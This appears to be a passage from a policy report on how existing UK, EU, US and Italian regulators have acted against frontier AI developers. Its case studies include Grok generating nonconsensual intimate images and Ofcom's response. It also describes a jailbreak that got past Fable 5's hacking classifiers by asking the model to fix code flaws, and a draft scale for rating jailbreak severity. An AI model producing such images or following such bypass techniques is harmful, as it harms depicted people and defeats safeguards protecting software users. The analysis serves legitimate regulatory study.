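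The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October. It lasts until the Commission finishes the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until it complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, that would mean a fine of up to €10 billion and daily penalties of up to about €14 million. Few companies would profit from ignoring such an order, though an appeal could still overturn it.

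The competition authorities in Italy and Brazil began investigating before the Commission did, and by February 2026 both had secured exemptions from Meta's policy for users in their countries. One company that had complained to the Commission said those cases showed how slowly the Commission was acting. Kirkwood attributes some of the difference to national authorities in the EU facing a lower legal threshold for interim measures than the Commission does. A regulator's speed seems to depend a good deal on how much it must prove before it can act.

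### What made a quick order possible

The WhatsApp case shows that an existing regulator can issue a binding order against one of the world's largest technology companies in about six months. The Commission had a clear legal duty to protect competition, an emergency power, and a penalty large enough to worry Meta. It was also better protected from political attack than Fels was, because its critics had complained for years that it acted too slowly against big technology companies.

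The Commission acted on harm to competition, and its remedy was to make more AI assistants available to more people. It did not have to judge whether an AI model was safe. A model that helped criminals attack hospitals would not meet the test for interim measures unless it also damaged competition. A safety regulator would need its own power to make urgent orders, and even an order made in 187 days could come after the developer had released its next model.

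The regulator would also have to decide what to order. The Commission could tell Meta to restore the terms it had offered eight months earlier, which everyone involved already understood. If a new model turned out to have a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, there might be no safe version to go back to, and the regulator might have to order the developer to withdraw the model.

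## What can existing regulators do to a frontier AI developer?

The European Commission could give Meta an order because competition law already applied to Meta itself. Most British regulators have less power over the companies that build frontier AI. They can put a lot of pressure on a bank or a social network that uses a model, but they can act against the developer only if it also does something they regulate, such as handling personal data or running a search engine.

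### Who the existing powers bind

At least 13 UK regulators have remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Three of them gave evidence to MPs and peers on 4 February 2026: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). Their evidence appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), an uncorrected transcript that the witnesses had not yet had a chance to amend. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the financial regulators' powers as well. In outline, the main ones are:

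| Regulator | Main law | Mildest measure | Most severe measure | Who it binds | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | Supervision and discussion | Fines, or a court order restricting access to the service | Companies running social, search or pornography services | No power to approve or refuse a product |
| ICO | UK GDPR; Data (Use and Access) Act | Advice and supervised trials | Fines and enforcement notices | Developers and deployers that handle personal data | Companies must consult it on high-risk uses of data, but it has no veto |
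| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Guidance | Fines on firms and managers, or loss of authorisation | The financial firm that deploys the model | The firm needs authorisation, but the model does not |
| Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA, jointly | The same Act, as amended in 2023 | Information requests and annual reviews | Special rules that the regulators can enforce | Suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical | No |

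Ofcom's reach depends on what kind of service a company runs. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that AI chatbots and image generators "do not fall squarely" within its online safety remit. If a company ignores Ofcom's fines, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to the service, though as of February it had never done so. Breeze expected Ofcom to need this power mostly against small foreign companies, because large technology firms have staff and investments in Britain that they want to protect.

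The ICO can get closest to the developer. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said its remit runs from training a model to the apps people install on their phones. Under new powers, it will be able to compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside technical report on how the company builds and tests a system. But the ICO still has to find a problem with how the company handles personal data, so a model's skill at hacking would not be enough by itself. Malcolm accepted that there are "open questions around foundation models", the large general-purpose models that many products depend on.

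Competition regulators can act directly against a developer that abuses its market power. Workplace regulators can also act against a developer directly, since every developer is an employer. In the United States, OSHA could inspect a developer's offices much as it inspects a factory, but it would do so to protect the people who work there, and most of the people a frontier model might harm are elsewhere.

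Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked witnesses from three regulators whether they could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The ICO and the EHRC said they could not, and Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom can't either. She compared AI products with medicines, which have their own regulator. Under their present powers, regulators will usually start escalating enforcement against a developer when its model is already in use.

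### Why rely on sector regulators?

One argument for the existing regulators is that many AI failures have little to do with the model. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee about the tax authority's attempt to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of cases, the people had not permanently left. The travel data was misleading because some had come home over the land border from the Republic of Ireland and others had never taken their flight. Testing by the developer would not have revealed this. An official who knows how people travel to and from Northern Ireland might have spotted it quickly.

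Facial recognition shows why a regulator may need to examine both a model and its use. Stephenson cited a Home Office report that found the algorithm used on the police national database had a false match rate of up to 9.9 per cent for black women. Better training data might reduce this technical fault. But she also said that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Even a perfectly accurate system would not change that, because the police choose where to put the cameras.

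Existing regulators can also act without waiting for Parliament to pass new laws. Data protection law makes organisations responsible for outcomes, whatever technology they use. When the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, it argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use a system is responsible for what it does with the results.

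The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, by John Nay and Troy Paredes of Norm Ai, makes a similar case for American agencies. They argue that agencies already have valuable knowledge of the fields they regulate, and should hire more engineers and AI researchers to work beside their lawyers. They also want agencies to relax requirements that don't suit AI. Norm Ai sells AI, so it would gain from looser requirements, but the argument for hiring engineers doesn't depend on loosening them.

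Financial firms seem fairly content with the current rules. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance, and he received 140 written submissions. Mills (2026) reports in *The Mills Review* that respondents wanted the FCA to explain how its rules apply to AI, and did not ask it to replace them. Mills agrees that the framework is sound, at least while people still make the decisions. He expects it to come under more strain as AI systems start to act for themselves and firms rely more on outside developers.

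### From the bank to its model supplier

If a bank uses an AI loan assistant, the FCA can ask the bank why it refused an applicant, fine it for treating customers badly, and hold a named senior manager personally responsible. These powers should be enough if the fault is in the bank's own instructions to the assistant.

If the fault began with the developer, or in how the model and the bank's systems interact, the bank may be unable to explain it. Reed and colleagues note that even a developer that knows of a weakness may keep it confidential. Existing rules assume that the organisation responsible for a risk can both understand and control it, but here the developer has much of the knowledge that the legally responsible bank would need.

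The FCA has some influence over a bank's suppliers through the bank's contracts. When a bank outsources its computing, it must ensure that the supplier reports any development that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and opens its data and premises to inspection where necessary. This has worked reasonably well for ordinary outsourcing, where suppliers now offer special terms for financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect developers to resist such promises for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), because nobody can predict an agent's actions well enough to guarantee them. A single bank may also have little bargaining power. Mills found that financial firms depend on a few American models and a handful of cloud companies.

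Sanctions also weaken as they move up the chain. Suppose the bank pays the developer £10 million a year and the developer has annual revenue of £20 billion. If the FCA makes the bank stop using the model, the developer loses 0.05 per cent of its revenue. If 100 such banks had to stop, it would lose 5 per cent, which might change its mind about a safeguard, but the FCA would be taking a working tool away from 100 banks at once, which could be very disruptive. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A developer could reasonably doubt that the FCA would impose such a ban.

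### Critical suppliers to the financial system

Since January 2025, the financial regulators have been able to oversee some suppliers more directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It generally does so on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

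A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. It must also assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and rehearse its response to incidents. The regulators can demand information and write further rules. A bank remains responsible for managing the risks from its own suppliers.

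The Treasury has not yet designated any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, went to the parts of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle that provide cloud services. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Google builds frontier models, but the Treasury designated its cloud business, and the Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, does not mention AI. Oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends.

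In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links the committee's concern to a cloud infrastructure outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms. The Treasury has started with the cloud companies, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent outages. It says it may designate more suppliers but expects the total to remain small.

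Designating a frontier developer would help if an outage in its service disabled the assistants of dozens of banks, and it might also help if a faulty update made all of those assistants give bad answers. It would do much less about a model that works as intended and is very good at hacking, because the regime is designed to keep services running. Regulators would assess whether banks can rely on the model, but it might be more urgent to ask whether the developer should have released it at all.

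Foreign ownership makes British oversight harder. Reed and colleagues warn that a supplier's home government may object to it. British regulators plan to cooperate with their counterparts in the supplier's home country, which works best if that country has similar rules. The United States may have no equivalent regulator for an American developer.

The regulators should at least get a better view of which financial firms depend on which suppliers. From 2027, financial firms will have to report more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If most large banks turn out to use the same two models, the case for designating those developers will be much easier to make.

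### When customers bypass the bank

Someone who asks a chatbot where to invest their pension may never deal with a regulated firm. Mills reports that about 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while 9 per cent use traditional advisers. Many don't realise they may have no formal way to get compensation if the answer is wrong.

A company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out certain activities as a business, such as giving personal recommendations about investments. A general-purpose chatbot can influence the same investment decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Regulated firms told Mills that this is unfair, because the rules stop them from offering the kind of personal help that a chatbot provides. The firms have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the present rules discourage advice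 from firms that customers can complain about and leave people to rely on companies without that protection.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the issue within three to six months of his July 2026 report. He also suggested something close to an enforcement pyramid, in which the FCA would monitor how people use these tools, talk to the companies, and prepare graduated measures for specific activities, with a planned route from monitoring to enforcement. The Treasury can already regulate a particular activity, on the FCA's recommendation, without requiring the company to obtain full authorisation. Mills also wants the government to consider giving the FCA wider powers over critical suppliers, along with some of the powers the Competition and Markets Authority has over digital markets.

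These proposals would give the FCA real power over frontier developers, but only over how their models affect people's finances. The FCA could act once it had evidence of harm to consumers, distorted competition or firms exploiting gaps in the rules. Waiting for such evidence is sensible for bad pension advice, which the FCA can often put right with compensation. The FCA's leadership decides whether to adopt any of these proposals.

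### How guidance can soften a duty

The law on paper can be stricter than the law in practice. Data protection and financial regulation both tell firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory it doesn't matter why a firm failed. Reed and colleagues explain how these duties become weaker once the regulator issues guidance:

1. The law requires an outcome, such as fair treatment of people's data.
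2. The regulator publishes guidance on how to achieve it, mostly by setting up systems to find and reduce risks.
3. The regulator's enforcement policy states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will usually only have to fix the problem for the future.
4. Even a good system can't remove every risk, so the regulator finds it difficult to justify a heavy penalty for one failure.

By the end, the firm has to show "due diligence", which is more than ordinary care but much less than a guarantee. Suppose the guidance tells the bank to test a loan model for bias before using it. The bank does so, but the developer later updates the model and the assistant starts rejecting good applicants. The bank may have broken the law, but a regulator would probably only ask it to fix the assistant.

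This leniency is useful because firms would soon stop listening to a regulator that punished them for following its advice, and the lower half of the enforcement pyramid depends on firms listening. The ICO's published enforcement policy broadly follows the pyramid. It provides for stronger measures as problems become more frequent or severe, and more favourable treatment for organisations that report their own mistakes. It also lets the ICO use its strongest powers immediately in "serious or high-risk cases", so a developer can't count on facing milder measures first.

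If the technology changes faster than the guidance, a developer that had followed out-of-date advice would have a good argument for a light penalty, even if the advice obviously no longer made sense. The more basic problem at the moment is that the advice is missing. Reed and colleagues write that the ICO's AI guidance covers only systems from before generative AI, and that British regulators' work on autonomous AI had produced only research papers and consultations by July 2026. They think this makes firms reluctant to spend money on safeguards that the regulator might later judge inadequate.

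Firms may also prefer not to monitor their AI systems closely, because monitoring produces evidence of failures that a regulator can use against them. A bank that hardly monitors its assistant can say it didn't know about the failures. The ICO's promise to reward self-reporting gives firms a reason to monitor, but it will work only if they believe the reward outweighs the benefit of not knowing.

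### Money and expertise

The three regulators at the February hearing were in very different positions. Ofcom had about 100 technology experts, apparently including around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, though Breeze's wording could also mean the 60 were additional. He said the speed of change was Ofcom's biggest challenge, but that it had the resources to keep up. Ofcom also has an estimated 150,000 services to regulate, so those experts can't spend all their time on a few frontier developers.

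The EHRC has strong powers to gather evidence about a discriminatory system, but Stephenson said it mainly lacks the capacity to use them. Its budget was £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to do its legal duties, and had not changed since. She called this a 35 per cent cut over ten years. Meanwhile, the EHRC had taken on extra work, such as overseeing companies' reports on the gender pay gap. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before its last spending review, but according to Stephenson it never did so with the EHRC.

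Regulators who appear before Parliament have a good reason to ask for more money, so their evidence on this point should be discounted somewhat. Breeze's answer makes that evidence more believable because he did not claim that Ofcom was short of funds. Malcolm said only that the ICO could always do more with more resources. In any case, the government's £10 million for regulators' AI skills was a small sum, less than £800,000 each if shared equally among 13 regulators.

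Expertise may be harder to get than money. Mills wants the FCA to work more closely with the AI Security Institute and to build its own ability to assess AI models, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms and developers tell it. He said this should not become a system for certifying models. Reed and colleagues are more pessimistic. They suspect that only the major AI companies have enough skilled people to analyse the risks across the whole financial system, and suggest that the law might require those companies to do the analysis. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation and has the same weakness, since a regulator that can't do the analysis may also be unable to check it. Microsoft, now a designated supplier, helped pay for Reed and colleagues' research.

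### Several regulators, one company

Carol Heimer, an American sociologist, argued in 2011 that responsive regulation breaks down when several bodies share jurisdiction over the same organisation. An enforcement pyramid assumes that a single regulator remembers how the firm behaved last time. Records of a frontier AI developer's behaviour are likely to be spread across several regulators.

If a developer's chatbot leaked personal data in March, discriminated against disabled customers in June and helped users share illegal images in September, the ICO, the EHRC and Ofcom would each deal with one incident. Each would see a first offence and start with advice. A single regulator would have seen three failures in seven months and would probably have moved on to penalties, which the developer in this example avoids without trying to.

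A single finding could also lead to several investigations at once. Reed and colleagues point out that if a bank finds bias in its AI because the FCA made it look, the same finding could show that it has broken data protection law and, if it operates in the EU, the AI Act. The risk of multiple investigations would undermine the frank conversations that Braithwaite saw between mine inspectors and safety directors, because a director who trusts one inspector may still keep quiet if the information will reach three others.

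Regulators can also make incompatible demands. Data protection law requires companies to use as little personal data as they can. Malcolm told the committee that using less data can sometimes make an AI system more biased, which equality law is supposed to prevent. A developer that satisfies the privacy regulator could therefore get into trouble with the equality regulator. Someone has to decide how much data to use, because neither law specifies an amount.

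Britain's main way of coordinating its regulators is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in July 2020. Its members, the Competition and Markets Authority, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom, have formed joint teams to share knowledge and develop common views on subjects such as algorithms and encryption. Breeze said that Ofcom talks to the ICO very regularly, partly because they share an office. The EHRC is not a member, but it has worked with the forum's members on a one-off project about fairness in AI.

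The forum can help its members agree on what the law means and warn each other about a company. Each regulator still has to use its own powers, under its own statute, to deal with its own kind of harm, so four members may agree that a model is dangerous without any of them being able to stop its release. Mills called the existing coordination "excellent" but recommended more of it, including a plan for AI incidents that hit many firms at once, which would set out who does what and when to escalate. Witnesses at the February hearing were open to a new coordinating body, provided it left specialist matters to them.

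Shortly before leaving her job as information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham told Parliament that regulators needed compulsory audits and better legal routes for sharing information, so that technology companies could not go "forum shopping or running one regulator against another", according to Computer Weekly. In the chatbot example, with shared files, Ofcom would know in September about the trouble in March and June. It would still have to decide whether a breach of another regulator's rules justified a tougher response to a breach of its own.

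## What happened when existing regulators acted against AI models?

Ofcom, the US Commerce Department and Italy's data protection authority have each used existing law against a well-known AI model. Ofcom began near the bottom of its enforcement pyramid in January 2026 and had not imposed a penalty by December. The other two began close to the top. All three companies changed their products within about a month, so Ofcom's gradual approach wasn't obviously slower at getting results, but it left the product running in the meantime. The other two regulators stopped the products at once but have since faced harder legal questions.

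### Grok on X

xAI's chatbot Grok has a standalone service and an account on X (formerly Twitter), where users can ask it for pictures. In early January 2026, there were widespread reports of people using the account to digitally undress real people in photographs and make sexual images of children. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already a crime in Britain, and creating or requesting one without consent became unlawful on 6 February.

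Ofcom moved up quickly for a week and then stayed where it was:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself | Persuasion, with a deadline |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | In effect, a public warning |
| 15 January | Ofcom notes that X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people | No change |
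| The following week | Ofcom sends X legally binding demands for information | Still a warning, but Ofcom can fine X for not answering |
| 3 February | Ofcom explains why it is not investigating xAI | No change |
| 14 October | Ofcom sets aside the child-safety part of the case | A step down on those duties |

When it announced the investigation, Ofcom (2026) said it could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The threat was believable because, in less than a year, Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one of £1 million against a pornography company.

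X announced its changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, which is roughly how the lower half of the pyramid should work. Ofcom was not the only source of pressure, because X was also getting a great deal of bad publicity. In February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" to check X's claims, in which its researchers would test X and Grok with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation.

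The October decision arose from a problem with no direct connection to the Grok reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that, under specific conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see some pornography behind X's age checks. Ofcom raised this with X, which fixed it immediately. Ofcom then stopped assessing X's compliance with three sets of duties: to assess the risks to children, to protect children from harmful content, and to handle reports and complaints about such content. It made no finding on any of them and may return to them if new information appears.

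This fixed the problem quickly, with very little burden on either side. It also left X with no official breach on its record for those duties, although Ofcom found a real fault. Karen Yeung's complaint that under the enforcement pyramid a firm can escape punishment by cooperating afterwards applies fairly directly here.

The rest of the case concerns illegal content, including the intimate images that prompted it. By 2 December, 324 days after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. If it issues one, X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months, and that a fair process would make its decisions "stick".

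### Why Ofcom left xAI out

Suppose a man gives Grok a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without her clothes. If he uses the Grok account on X and the picture appears in a post, other users can see it, and X has legal duties to limit the risk and take the picture down. If he uses the standalone Grok service and only he receives the picture, those duties generally don't apply, even though the model has done the same thing.

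Ofcom (2026) explained why in its February update. The Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the internet and can't produce pornography. If it can produce pornography, the company must check that users are adults. Age checks may keep the picture away from children, but they don't protect the colleague.

Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images. It was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a narrower case about age checks. Ofcom had earlier fined an AI "nudification" site under the same limitation, for lacking robust age checks and not for what it did to people's photographs.

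The ICO, the data protection regulator, could go further. On 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers Grok's development as well as its use. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so data protection law fits this case unusually well.

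Together, the two regulators cover most of what went wrong. Most people would probably want to know whether xAI should have released an image generator that could do this, but neither regulator has to decide that.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block requests that look like hacking, and an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend software against attack.

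Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other technology executives reportedly warned the Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

Accounts of what happened next differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that nobody in government had mentioned such a threat before. Anthropic declined to withdraw the models voluntarily.

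At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use the two models. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a copy of the letter described by Fortune (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

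Even by the government's account, the administration tried persuasion for less than a day. Three days after the launch, it went from a telephone call to something close to the top sanction in one afternoon, without first issuing a fine or a written warning with a deadline for a repair.

Lutnick's order also restricted only foreigners, because export law regulates what foreigners can obtain, even though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order amounted to a full recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept the model running in the United States without fixing the weakness.

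Lifting the restrictions took longer than imposing them. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift them once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

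Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable new models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research.

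It is unclear which of these changes satisfied the Commerce Department. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what was done about foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, which suggests that foreign access in itself was never the main concern.

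### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said another company's claim that it could jailbreak Mythos had alarmed the administration. Fortune also relayed a press report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos. The report could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

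Anthropic's account is much more detailed, though the company had an interest in restoring access to its model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, Anthropic had added that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested could write the same code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

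If those tests are right, what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was not dangerous. The tests are weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker might have got by using the same technique on a harder target. Anthropic argues that the technique could not have gone much further, because its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Amazon's method only got through blocks of that kind. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. According to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, though the company expected that someone eventually would.

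The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had researchers who could have helped to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic says that they tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that these were extraordinarily strong. Yet Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place before the order and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping this review saves time but removes a chance for another agency to notice a mistake.

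Acting first and investigating afterwards can be reasonable if the possible harm is large enough. But the order also seemed to imply that one narrow jailbreak is enough for a ban, which is harder to defend. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, developers could meet this standard only by releasing nothing, and a sanctioned firm could not return to lighter enforcement by complying. In practice, the department was more lenient, since it lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique and made some promises.

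There was no agreed scale of severity that officials could have used to choose a milder response. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

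By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. A regulator could base its enforcement on the scores, setting a repair deadline for a low score and ordering immediate withdrawal for a very high one. It would need to do its own scoring, because a developer has an interest in calling jailbreaks of its own models minor.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

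The department did not publish the letter or its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the letter was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department sends such letters fairly regularly, mostly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. It was also the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

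Letting someone use a chatbot may not count as exporting it, because the model stays on a server and the user receives only its answers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog accepts that each answer is released to a user, but points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled answers. If the Commerce Department was worried about answers the models might give in future, that would also be a problem, because its own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. In principle, the department could have added the models to its list of controlled technologies.

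Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is less sceptical and finds the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the department lifted the order within three weeks, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

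The secrecy also made it hard to rule out a grudge against Anthropic. The company had been in dispute with the Pentagon since asking for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its technology was. If developers come to share the second view, they may become less frank about what their models can do, and regulators would lose one of their better sources of information.

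Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that Lutnick had met none of these conditions.

The order affected companies that had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that their own software might call Fable 5 without their noticing, especially if it automatically adopted the newest model. The order also influenced OpenAI, which later in June limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers approved by the US government because the administration had asked it to. Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big gun" is supposed to work this way, with polite requests succeeding because everybody knows what could follow. But their regulator's powers are written down in advance, so a firm can judge whether it could lawfully refuse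 a request.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began with a severe measure. On 20 March 2023, a fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' data. Ten days later, the Garante used its urgent powers to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April, after OpenAI had offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban on certain conditions. ChatGPT was back in Italy by 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

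OpenAI responded to the block within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and adding an age check (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

The penalties took much longer and didn't last. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante had found, among other things, that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls this the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount. A year later the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision.

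The court ruled on which authority should have handled the case, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Garante's case was still going on. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches but kept its files on breaches it considered finished. The court held that the Garante should have handed over all the files, because it had not yet made a final decision.

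Commentators disagree about who, if anyone, can punish breaches that ended before OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish authority to take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland may have no authority over them, in which case nobody can punish them. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU base. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all of their cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine. Another court might not accept that, but a developer with good lawyers would certainly try it.

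### Gradual and immediate severity compared

Ofcom escalated in steps, as the enforcement pyramid prescribes. The Commerce Department escalated with almost no intermediate steps, but de-escalated in stages after Anthropic made a repair. The Garante started with its most disruptive measure, a block, and relaxed it when OpenAI cooperated. It tried to impose a fine 19 months after the block.

| | Ofcom and Grok | Commerce Department and Fable 5 | Garante and ChatGPT |
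|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's first move | A request for an explanation | Calls for withdrawal, then an order the same day | A temporary ban |
| From first move to a changed product | 10 days | 18 days | 29 days |
| Was the product running meanwhile? | Yes | No | Not in Italy |
| Fine | None by 2 December 2026 | None | €15 million, annulled |
| What the regulator published | Each main step, and the limits of its powers | Neither the order nor the evidence | Its decisions, though it later took the fine off its website |
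| Main legal weakness | No power over images made privately with a chatbot | Doubt over whether using a model is an export | Lost authority before it reached a decision |

People could keep making images with Grok during the ten days, and nobody can reliably recall an image once others have copied it, so the response was less impressive than it looks. Fable 5 was unavailable from the first evening. Those 18 days would have been well worth the disruption if the danger had been real, but if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, a very large number of people lost a useful tool for almost no benefit. A regulator that acts this early will sometimes be wrong, so it needs to be able to correct itself quickly. The Commerce Department corrected itself in under three weeks, which is fast for a government, but it did so mostly in private talks.

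Ofcom had no quick way to make X turn off one feature of Grok for a few weeks. It can order X to take specific steps only after finding that X broke the law. Before then, it can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off the service, but Ofcom says the bar for this is high and worries about the effect on free speech. It would have done better with a power stronger than a letter but milder than blocking the website, closer to the interim measures that the European Commission used over WhatsApp.

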